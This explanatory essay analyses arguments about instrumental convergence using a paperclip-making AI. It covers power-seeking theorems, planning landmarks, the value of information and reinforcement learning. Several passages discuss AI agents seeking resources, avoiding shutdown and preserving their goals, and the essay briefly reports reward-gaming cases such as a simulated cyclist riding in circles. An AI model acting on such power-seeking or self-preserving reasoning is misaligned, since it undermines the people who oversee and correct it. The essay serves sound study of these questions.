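In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two parts of Bostrom's thesis by arguing that something can be useful to have without being worth the time, cost and risk of getting it. His example is that a billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few try to become billionaires. A system told to bring a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources or improve its own thinking.

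The distinction also applies to wire. If one spool is enough for the hour, a second ten-minute trip for a spare would cut output from 7,500 clips to 6,000, so the spare would be nice to have but isn't worth fetching. Without the first spool, though, the agent can't make any clips. Gallow's point therefore limits how much wire the agent should get without casting doubt on the claim that it should get some.

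Defenders of convergence have replied that a superintelligence could get resources and technology at so little cost that doing so would usually be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the costs low without assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a fair answer when those desires are unknown, but if the agent wants only paperclips, the cost of any project is the number of paperclips it gives up, and better technology could well reduce that number.

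Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that even if intelligent agents are likely to pursue some power, it doesn't follow that they will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that the mathematical results on power-seeking, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, don't support the claim that agents will pursue that much power. Some of them show only that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid being shut down. The results also assume very little about the designers, although people want to know how systems will behave given the choices that designers actually make. Finally, he finds it odd to model a machine's mind with tools too simple to describe a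 human one while supposing that the machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity.

A defender can reply that an agent that values only clips lacks the other values that hold Thorstad back. Omohundro compared his chess robot to a "paranoid human sociopath" for much the same reason, and recommended giving such systems cooperative goals. This reply works for the imagined agent, but leaves open whether people will build anything like it. Thorstad's example also doesn't count against the idea that an agent will seek specific means to its goal. He has ordinary reasons to want money and gets it by working, just as an agent with scruples could buy its wire instead of stealing it.

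Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin sets out Bostrom's argument in three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal that a superintelligent agent might have.
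3. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first step but thinks the second needs an account of promotion that nobody has supplied. He considers accounts based on probability and on a relation of fit between actions and goals, and concludes that both undermine the argument. One reason to be careful with the word "promotes" is that whether an action promotes a goal can depend on what the action is compared with. In the spare spool example, fetching two spools promotes clip-making compared with sitting idle, but not compared with fetching one. Supporters of convergence could avoid the word by comparing expected utilities, but they would still have to show that acquiring extreme amounts of resources has the highest expected utility for almost any goal.

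Getting the first spool of wire still promotes making clips, on any sensible understanding of "promotes". Sharadin's own umbrella example relies on goals having specific means.

### When nobody knows what the agent wants

Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Gallow starts from this thesis and asks what to expect of a rational agent whose desires are picked at random from all the possible ones. Gallow gives each possible world *w* a random value *U*(*w*) and assumes that every world has the same average value, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that each world's value is independent of every other's.

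Now compare two actions, A and B. The difference in their expected utilities is

Σ [P(*w* | A) − P(*w* | B)] × *U*(*w*)

The probabilities for each action add up to one, so the terms in square brackets add up to zero and the common average cancels out. The remainder is as likely to be positive as negative, so the agent is equally likely to prefer either action, even if A is seizing a steelworks and B is staring at a wall.

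With three or more options, some biases appear. If the random values follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The spread of an action's possible expected utilities is proportional to √Σ P(*w* | *a*)², which is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and ½ for one with four equally likely outcomes. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be either the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three options have chances of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen, which is a mild preference.

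Decisions with several stages produce two more biases. The first is towards choices that leave more choices for later. For example, an agent might be offered a hundred prizes, one a day, in a game that ends as soon as it takes one. If it settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, it has only a one in a hundred chance of taking the first prize, because ninety-nine of the hundred plans begin by waiting. The second bias is towards keeping present desires, as Bostrom predicted, since an agent with different desires might later choose something it doesn't want now. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement.

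This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from complete ignorance of an AI's goals, but the third condition makes the desires very strange. If we learned that the agent loves a world with a million clips, we would still know nothing about how it would feel about the same world with one more clip. An agent that cares only about the number of clips does not have desires like that. It gives the same value to all worlds with the same number of clips, however much they differ in other ways, which is why steel is useful to it. Gallow grants the random choice of desires for the sake of argument, and says it is fair to think that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. The result does not affect the claim about specific means, because that claim assumes we already know the goal.

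### Reasons not to improve

Salib argues that self-improvement is dangerous for the agent itself. It otherwise seems like the surest sub-goal on Bostrom's list, since a more capable agent should be better at almost anything. In one of Salib's examples, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware that the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal might not help. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two are competitors, and the new one is stronger.

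Salib's argument depends on the order in which an AI system gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of an improved system that doesn't share its goal, and making sure that the improved system does share it. He expects most systems to recognise the danger before they can remove it, and therefore to hold back from improving themselves. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the choice is left to the AI systems.

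The degree of danger depends on the wording of the goal. The clip maximiser in LessWrong's definition counts all clips, whoever makes them. It could accept being taken apart by a successor that would make more, if it was confident that the successor would still want clips. It may be hard to be that confident. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described self-modification as very sensitive, because a subtle change in an agent's goals could ruin its whole future by its present standards. He concluded that systems would think carefully before improving themselves, whereas Salib concludes that many of them wouldn't do it. Some improvements, such as a faster processor, presumably carry less of this risk than building a new mind.

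Salib accepts the rest of the convergence thesis, and his argument depends on it, because the successor is dangerous only if it seeks resources and protects itself. He shows that the general means can conflict, so an agent that wants to survive may have to turn down an upgrade. The conflict doesn't affect specific means. The paperclip AI in his example seeks steel without anyone telling it to.

### Knowing enough and searching well enough

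The chess-program objection does apply to specific means. Responsible Intelligent Systems argued that a program's goal means nothing outside the set of options people defined it for. In the formula, this concerns *a*. If fetching wire isn't among the actions the agent can consider, even a perfect definition of *U* won't help.

Even with the right actions available, the agent has to find a good combination of them. A plan with twenty steps and ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that assuming an agent can maximise expected utility amounts to assuming that it is "more or less omniscient". They claim only that a less perfect agent would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. The claim about wire needs the same qualification. Kant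 said that the means had to be within the agent's power, but the agent also has to know what they are.

An agent can sometimes notice that it doesn't know enough. Bostrom mentions the standard way to value a piece of information, which is to compare the best expected result with and without it. Suppose a clip maker can use a load of scrap that will yield 9,000 clips if it is clean and none if it contains too much copper, which the agent thinks is 30 per cent likely. It could instead use some wire that is sure to yield 5,000 clips. Without a test, the scrap is the better choice, at 0.7 × 9,000 = 6,300 clips. With a perfect test, the agent could use the scrap when it is clean and the wire when it isn't, for an average of 0.7 × 9,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 7,800. The test is worth 1,500 clips, and the agent would arrange one without being told to. But it has to suspect the copper first. If its world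 model gives the scrap no chance of being bad, the test's calculated value is zero, and the agent will go ahead and make brittle wire.

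## What follows from a goal once the world is known

Whether a claim such as "making paperclips requires ore" is true depends on where the paperclips are made. Automated planning, the branch of AI that includes STRIPS, has an exact test for such claims, but the test requires a description of the world as well as the goal.

### Planning tasks and landmarks

Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, use the same kind of hand-written actions as STRIPS. Their planning task has three parts:

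- *A* is a set of actions. Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), and lists of the facts it adds, add(*a*), and deletes, del(*a*).
- *I* is the set of facts that are true at the start.
- *G* is the set of facts that must be true at the end.

The agent can take action *a* if the current state *s* contains everything in pre(*a*). The new state is (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), that is, the old facts plus the new ones, minus whatever the action makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns *I* into a state containing everything in *G*.

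A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every plan. More exactly, *L* is a landmark if, for every plan ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩, there is some *i* from 0 to *n* such that *L* is true after the first *i* actions. The starting facts and the goal facts are trivially landmarks, so the interesting ones are those in between, which correspond to Kant's indispensable means. A single plan in which a fact is never true proves that the fact isn't a landmark.

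A goal can also imply an order for the work. In one toy-block puzzle, block B has to end up on D, and C on A, but D starts on top of C. A planner could achieve half of its goal by putting B on D straight away, but it would then have to take B off again to get at C. Hoffmann and colleagues, who use this example, call freeing C first a "reasonable" order. The order is only advice, because in some puzzles every solution has to undo something along the way.

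### The supply chain as a planning task

The paperclip business, greatly simplified, needs five kinds of action, plus borrowing to supply the money:

| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Bend | Have wire | Have clips |
| Draw | Have steel | Have wire |
| Smelt | Have ore | Have steel |
| Mine | Have money | Have ore |
| Buy an item | Have money; item is on sale | Have the item |
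| Borrow | Nothing | Have money |

A planner can find landmarks by working backwards from the goal. At each step, it lists the actions that could produce the fact in question and looks for a precondition they all share.

1. Only bending produces clips, and bending needs wire. "Have wire" is therefore a landmark.
2. Wire comes from drawing or from buying. Drawing needs steel and buying needs money, so the two actions share no precondition, and if wire is on sale the search stops here.
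3. If nobody sells wire, drawing is the only source, and "have steel" is a landmark too.
4. If nobody sells steel either, it has to come from smelting, which makes "have ore" a landmark.

| What the agent can buy | Landmarks among wire, steel and ore | Does it have to mine? |
|---|---|---|
| None of them | Wire, steel, ore | Yes |
| Ore only | Wire, steel, ore | No |
| Steel, but not wire | Wire, steel | No |
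| Wire | Wire | No |

So the instruction "make paperclips" doesn't determine whether anyone has to mine ore. Two people who agree completely about the logic of means and ends could still disagree about whether a clip-making AI would open a mine, if they have different ideas about what is for sale. Even wire is a landmark only because the agent in the table can't buy finished clips. If the goal were just to have a box of clips, buying one would be the obvious plan. Buying existing clips wouldn't help LessWrong's maximiser, because its goal is to increase the total number of clips in existence.

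The table also has no way to melt scrap. If it did, and nobody sold wire or steel, every plan would need either ore or scrap. Neither would be a landmark on its own, but "ore or scrap" would be. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) credits Porteous and Cresswell with a method that finds these either-or landmarks.

Every route in the table costs money, so "have money" is a landmark for an agent that starts with none, but the backwards search above misses it when wire is on sale. Hoffmann and colleagues' program addresses this by considering, at each step, only the actions that could produce the fact soonest. The quickest way to get wire is to buy it, so "have money" becomes a candidate landmark.

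This shortcut can also suggest false landmarks. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller can get from A to D either through E or by a longer road through B and C. The program finds the short route first and wrongly proposes E as a landmark. To catch such errors, it removes every action that achieves a proposed landmark and checks whether the goal can still be reached. The traveller can still reach D without going through E, so the program drops E. The clip maker can neither buy nor mine without borrowing, so the program keeps money as a landmark.

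In this small world, Omohundro is right that an agent will seek resources whether or not its designers mention them, but only because every route costs money. An agent that started with a full spool of wire could go straight to bending it, and money would no longer be a landmark.

### How hard it is to find them all

The check is quick because it uses an easier version of the task, in which actions never make anything false, so an agent could spend the same thousand dollars twice. If even this easier task has no solution without the candidate, the real one can't have a solution either, and the candidate must be a landmark. But the program sometimes rejects a real landmark because the only plan that avoids it spends the money twice, which the easier task allows.

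There is probably no quick method that finds every landmark. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. The problem is this hard because showing that ore is a landmark means showing that no plan reaches the goal without ore, which is as hard as deciding whether a planning task has any solution.

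Finding only some of the landmarks can still be very useful. Hoffmann and colleagues gave them to existing planners as intermediate goals and tested the planners on eight kinds of problem. Two versions of a planner called FF became consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, while another planner, LPG, improved on about half the problem types. The plans were usually slightly longer. As with STRIPS, people had to write only the list of actions, not the intermediate goals.

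### From one box to a trillion clips

Landmarks cover only what an agent must do. When it can either buy steel or make it, the choice depends on cost, which depends on the size of the order.

Take a clip made from 10 cm of steel wire 1 mm thick. The wire has a volume of π × 0.05² × 10 ≈ 0.079 cubic centimetres, and at 7.85 grams per cubic centimetre it weighs about 0.62 grams. Now suppose, with invented prices, that steel costs $1,000 a tonne to buy or $400 a tonne to make, but that making it first requires a mine and a mill costing $600 million. For *q* tonnes,

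cost of buying = 1,000*q*

cost of making = 600,000,000 + 400*q*

The two are equal when 600*q* = 600,000,000, or *q* = 1 million tonnes, which is enough for about 1.6 trillion clips. Below that tonnage, an agent that wants its clips at the lowest cost will buy the steel.

A box of a hundred clips contains about six cents' worth of steel at this price. American paperclip makers use about 9,000 tonnes of steel a year, on Frohman's estimate. That much steel would cost them $9 million to buy and about $604 million to make. They could spread the cost of the mine over many years, but they would need about 110 years to use the million tonnes required to recover it, even ignoring interest.

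A million tonnes is still small for the steel industry. World output in 2025 was 1,848.9 million tonnes, according to worldsteel, and the fiftieth-largest producer made more than 8 million. S&P Global (2026) reported that 70 countries, which account for about 98 per cent of production, made 931.5 million tonnes in the first half of 2026. At that rate, they make a million tonnes in under five hours.

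At the other extreme, an order for four quadrillion clips in a single year would need about 2.5 billion tonnes of steel, well over the whole industry's annual output. The agent could not buy that much new steel at any price. It would have to add to the world's supply, either from ore or by melting down things that people are using. The actions and the wording of the goal are the same as for one box, but the larger quantity makes "ore or scrap" a landmark.

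Another reason to leave ore out of the objective is that obtaining it would make sense only for a paperclip order larger than any placed so far. But an agent that works out its own means needs to know the prices.

### When the agent's description is wrong

An agent can calculate landmarks only from its own list of actions, and mistakes in the list have predictable effects. If the list leaves out an action, the agent has fewer plans to choose from and may treat some facts as necessary when they aren't. For example, an agent that has never heard of steel merchants or wire merchants will conclude that it needs ore. If an action is missing a precondition, the agent instead has too many plans and may overlook a real landmark.

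In the extreme case, an agent knows no way to make clips. It has no plans, so every fact is trivially true in all of them and counts as a landmark, whether it is "have wire" or "have a trombone". Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the definition makes sense only if the task has a solution. This agent can't tell from the goal what to do next, even though the goal and the facts of metallurgy together imply that it needs wire.

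It could try to find out more, and whether that is worthwhile is itself a question about means.

### What information is worth

The copper test that was worth 1,500 clips is an instance of a general formula. If *x* is something the agent could find out before it acts, then

value of finding out *x* = E*ₓ*[ max*ₐ* E(*U* | *a*, *x*) ] − max*ₐ* E(*U* | *a*)

The first term is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with the answer, and the second is the highest it can achieve without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this increase in expected utility from the most that someone should pay for the information. The two can differ for risk-averse people, but they are equal for an agent whose utility is the number of clips and who pays in clips.

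Suppose an agent wants to fill an order for 3.2 trillion clips, or about two million tonnes of steel, as cheaply as possible. Buying the steel would cost $2.0 billion. The ore in a nearby hillside has a 60 per cent chance of being good, in which case making the steel would cost $1.4 billion. If the ore is poor, making the steel would cost $1,200 a tonne, or $3.0 billion in total.

- Without a survey, making the steel has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 3.0 = $2.04 billion. The agent buys instead, for $2.0 billion.
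- With a perfect survey, it makes the steel if the ore is good and buys it otherwise, for an average of 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 2.0 = $1.64 billion.

The survey is worth up to $360 million. Even one that is right only 80 per cent of the time, for either kind of ore, is worth $208 million. If a survey costs $20 million, the agent will commission one, although its objective doesn't mention geology. Learning about the hillside has become a sub-goal, just as getting wire did.

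With an order for 9,000 tonnes, the same survey is worth nothing, because buying would be cheaper whatever is in the hillside. The agent has a reason to learn something only if it might act differently as a result, so more knowledge doesn't always help a clip maker.

As with the unsuspected copper, the calculated value can also be zero because the agent's model leaves something out. Suppose residents of a village on the hillside could stop the mine in court, but the model allows only for good ore and poor ore. No term in the formula represents a lawsuit, so asking a lawyer looks worthless even with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. A faster computer would get the same answer. The agent doesn't have to be confident that there will be no lawsuit, because it may never have considered the possibility.

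### Knowing that something is missing

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, separate two kinds of ignorance about actions. An agent that doesn't realise it is missing some actions ignores them. In the more interesting case, the agent knows it may be missing some and can take an "explore" action that might reveal a new one. It can't describe what it is looking for, but it has an estimate of the chance of finding something. This chance, *D*(*j*, *t*), depends on the number of actions left to find, *j*, and the number of failed attempts so far, *t* − 1.

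As an agent keeps trying, its chance of succeeding on the next try can rise, fall or stay the same. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each try, because there are fewer places left to look. A mathematician who has searched for a proof for years may think it increasingly likely that there isn't one. If the attempts are random, the chance stays the same.

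These differences matter a great deal in the long run. If one useful action remains, the probability that the agent never finds it is the product of all its chances of failing:

(1 − *D*(1, 1)) × (1 − *D*(1, 2)) × (1 − *D*(1, 3)) × …

If the chance of finding the action is 1 per cent on every attempt, this product shrinks to zero, and the chance of having found nothing after 500 attempts is below 1 per cent. But if the chance on attempt *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², falling from a quarter to a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the infinite product is exactly one half. The agent could then explore for ever and still have an even chance of never finding the action.

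Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent unaware of some actions can learn to act almost as well as possible in a reasonable time, only after an exponentially long time, or never, depending on how likely it is to discover those actions. The negative results hold even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action would be worth. For instance, it may know that a proof of some famous conjecture would be very valuable without knowing the proof. They conclude that if a robot would take exponential time to discover the actions it needs, human engineers have to design them.

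This is a better argument for Kruel's side than his remarks about waiting for the continents to drift. But it is about know-how, and it applies only when the machine is unlikely to come across a needed action, which people can check. In that case, designers need to supply the action, however clearly the goal calls for it.

### What a competent agent must know

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent uses a world model to choose means. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine could behave intelligently without one, just by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. If he was right, a clip maker might succeed without any stored knowledge of what smelting does.

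Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is impossible for a sufficiently capable and versatile agent. They make three sets of assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities governing what happens never change.
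- A goal is to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and can offer alternatives, such as "mend the machine or find an engineer". The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of stages in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It does not choose its actions at random.

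Let *P* be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. From the agent's choices alone, it is possible to calculate an estimate *P̂* such that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If *P* is 0.9, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the estimate is within about 0.045 of the truth. For goals ten times as deep, it is within about 0.014. The estimate uses only the agent's behaviour, so whatever produces that behaviour must contain the information.

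In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices that resemble bets. Suppose a machine bends a clip correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an agent has to run it a hundred times. Before running the machine, the agent presses a red or a green button. If it presses red, it succeeds when at most *r* of the clips are good, and if it presses green, it succeeds when more than *r* are good. A competent agent presses green when *r* is 20 and red when *r* is 99. If someone repeats the question for every *r* from 0 to 100, the best possible agent will switch from green to red at around 90, which reveals how reliable the machine is. A less capable agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. The same method works for every action in every state.

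Richens and colleagues also tried this on an agent trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet their third assumption. They still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from it, and the model's average error fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The environment was tiny, but the experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on an agent being good at everything.

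*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since relaxed two of the assumptions. The result still holds if the agent acts partly at random or can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. A separate result shows that goals offering just two alternatives are enough if the agent doesn't act at random.

Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of extending the result to partly hidden environments. An optimal agent must know how the states are connected even if they all look identical to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states rather than to what the agent sees, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. There is also no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it has visited the right state often enough. Cifuentes notes that the result might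 no longer hold if speed mattered. This reservation is important because anyone who orders paperclips wants them reasonably soon.

### Why a clip maker could know less

The theorem doesn't require an agent to know about rare events. When *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. A generally competent agent could therefore treat a rare furnace explosion as impossible. A burnt-out furnace also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because the agent may be unable to return to its earlier state.

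This does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out anything about the probabilities from the behaviour of an optimal agent of this kind, because it only has to identify which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

Neither of these two results usefully covers the bare instruction to make a paperclip. The goal "eventually have a clip" has depth 1, however many furnaces the agent has to build along the way, because depth counts only the stages stated in the goal. The main theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and the result for short-sighted agents covers only goals for the very next step. An agent that could only make clips might therefore need much less than a full world model.

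*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an agent with a single objective has to know. The agent gets a fixed reward for being in each state, such as the number of clips there. As long as the reward isn't the same in every state, the best policy in an environment with *n* states and *m* actions contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. This is enough to specify the right action in each state, but specifying the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes could take infinitely many bits. So a clip maximiser has to know what to do with ore, but it needn't be able to predict what would happen if it did something else.

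Richens and colleagues show that an already competent agent must have a model of the world. They don't show that the agent uses this model to plan or, more important for the dispute over sub-goals, that an agent given a goal will acquire one. They also conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Someone who doubts that a machine could learn metallurgy from a count of paperclips can therefore accept the theorem and still argue that such a machine will never become competent.

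## The view that reward and experience are enough

Richens and colleagues left open whether an agent that starts with only a goal would ever become competent. In *Reward is enough*, four reinforcement-learning researchers argue that it could (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They argue that the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and planning, all serve to maximise reward, so an agent that pursues one simple reward in a rich enough environment should acquire them along the way. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, another of the four, co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

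One of their examples is very close to the paperclip maximiser. An agent gets one point each time it collects a round pebble, and the reward specifies nothing else. To collect a lot of pebbles, the agent may have to recognise them, find its way to beaches and understand tides. Later it may have to use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or build a corporation.

### What "enough" claims

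The word "enough" covers two claims. The first is that an agent that earns a lot of reward in some environment must have every ability needed to do so. This is nearly true by definition. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that performs well at earning reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Like Richens and colleagues' theorem, the claim assumes a competent agent and infers what it must have.

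"Reward is Enough" also conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will become competent in practice. This second claim is the one that matters for an AI told to make paperclips. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and it says that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. It also accepts that an agent may need some knowledge from the start, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Similarly, an agent running a furnace may need to know beforehand how to avoid blowing it up, because it can't learn this by repeated trials on the same furnace.

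They also concede that in a very long or endless stream of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". A clip count gives no such feedback until the whole supply chain is running. They answer that an agent can also learn from other signals, for example by predicting what it will observe next.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. His criticism seems fair when applied to the first claim, because it is hard to imagine an experiment that would refute it. Lecture slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which also fits the first claim better than the second, since people can test the second by building agents and seeing what they learn.

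Other critics objected to reducing everything an agent should care about to a single number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) made this case on the Alignment Forum in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, and a journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, discusses rewards made up of several numbers, one for each objective. They mainly worry about whether a powerful system would be safe, so their objection is more about unstated limits than about how an AI finds the means to its goal.

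Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think that future agents will learn mostly from their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), from the Alberta research institute Amii, summarises the change they expect as a move beyond learning solely from human data. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with human knowledge, in the form of about 100,000 formal proofs, but learned mostly from experience, generating about 100 million more proofs by trial and error.

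### Games in which the score was the only reward

The main evidence in *Reward is enough* is AlphaZero. Its reward was zero until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore 800 continuations and chooses a move, which the program plays against itself.
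3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the final result.

The search usually chooses slightly better moves than the network would alone, and the network learns to copy them. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and co-authors looked inside AlphaZero for ideas like those Deep Blue's programmers had written by hand. They tried to predict human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network at different stages of training, using very simple formulas. For many concepts, such as material and king safety, the predictions improved as training went on. This shows that the network contained the information, but not that the program used it to choose its moves.

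Lisa Schut and co-authors then looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were new to people. They identified patterns in the network that were uncommon in human games, found positions that illustrated them, and showed AlphaZero's moves to four grandmasters. All four did better on new positions afterwards. With so few players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the ideas or just improved with practice, but the result suggests that a system can gain knowledge from its own trials that nobody could have programmed into it.

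DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game. Its successor MuZero, described in 2019, had to learn a world model instead. The model only had to predict what mattered for choosing moves, such as future rewards and the likely winner, and didn't have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried something closer to everyday objects in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They put two teams in a simulated room with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, while the seekers' score was the reverse. Nobody got points for touching objects. The teams went through six stages:

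1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps in place before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters, which the simulator's physics happened to allow.
6. The hiders locked the boxes too.

Moving a ramp earns no reward in itself, so it is a sub-goal in the strict sense. But the teams needed about 132 million games to reach the fourth stage.

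### What the designers supplied

None of these systems started with nothing.

| System | What its designers supplied | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The exact rules, a search procedure, an opponent of equal strength | Which positions and moves are good |
| MuZero | A search procedure, the legal moves at each real turn, an opponent in the board games | What its moves lead to, and which are good |
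| Hide-and-seek agents | A simulated room, movable objects, an action for locking them, opponents that improve | How to use the objects to hide or to find others |

The psychologist Gary Marcus made this argument in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that the designers of AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, built in tree search rather than having the programs learn it from data. AlphaGo Zero's designers also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. Marcus thought AI would need more built-in structure, and suggested including ways to represent objects, places and causes, among other things.

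Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) contains a reply to Marcus, though Sutton may not have had him in mind. He says that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, but that search and learning did better as computers became faster. He concludes that people should build in only general methods for discovering things. Tree search is one of these methods, so building it into AlphaZero is consistent with his view.

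Marcus is right about how much the designers supplied, but they supplied few sub-goals. For example, they didn't tell AlphaZero to win a rook or the seekers to fetch a ramp. His argument therefore does little to support Kruel's view that people must define how to achieve a goal.

The rules are a bigger difficulty for the paperclip case. AlphaZero could play millions of games inside a computer because it was given the rules, and nobody can write down the rules of steelmaking as completely. MuZero shows that a system can learn without being given the rules, but it still needed an enormous number of games. An electric arc furnace takes roughly an hour to melt a load of scrap, so 44 million attempts in one furnace would take about 5,000 years.

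Playing against itself also helped AlphaZero a great deal, because its opponent improved as it did. Even as a beginner, it won some games and lost others, so it had varied results to learn from. A clip maker that works alone has no opponent matched to its skill.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

A reward is sparse if the agent gets it only on reaching the final goal. Suppose making a clip takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent choosing at random succeeds with probability

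(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

so it needs about a million attempts, on average, for its first clip. Until then, an attempt with nine correct choices scores the same as one with none.

Now suppose that something confirms each correct choice and the agent keeps its progress. Each step takes four guesses on average, so the whole chain takes about 40. An agent that also remembers which options have failed needs 25 on average and never more than 40. In general, *n* steps with *k* options each take about *kⁿ* attempts without confirmation and about *k* × *n* guesses with it. For twenty steps with four options each, those figures are about a trillion and 80.

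Most of the saving comes from the confirmation. Suppose the agent has to start again from the ore after every mistake but remembers the steps it got right. It will make three mistakes per step on average, so it needs about 31 attempts, still far fewer than a million.

A million attempts take little time in a fast simulator but are impossible in a steelworks. That figure applies to an agent that knows nothing about what its actions do. A planner like STRIPS, which already has a list of actions and their effects, can work out all ten steps before acting.

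### Adding rewards along the way

The obvious remedy is milestone rewards, given for steps toward the final goal, but these can teach the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a target, with no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward whenever it headed back toward the target.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designers give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its "potential", and add this bonus whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′:

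*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a clip maker's potential is 0 when it has nothing, 1 when it has ore, 2 when it has steel and 3 when it has wire. If we ignore discounting, it gains a point by turning steel into wire and loses that point by swapping the wire for steel again, so it gains nothing overall by repeating the cycle.

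The guarantee comes from adding up the bonuses over time. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

Σ γ*ᵗF*(*sₜ*, *sₜ*₊₁) = −Φ(*s*₀)

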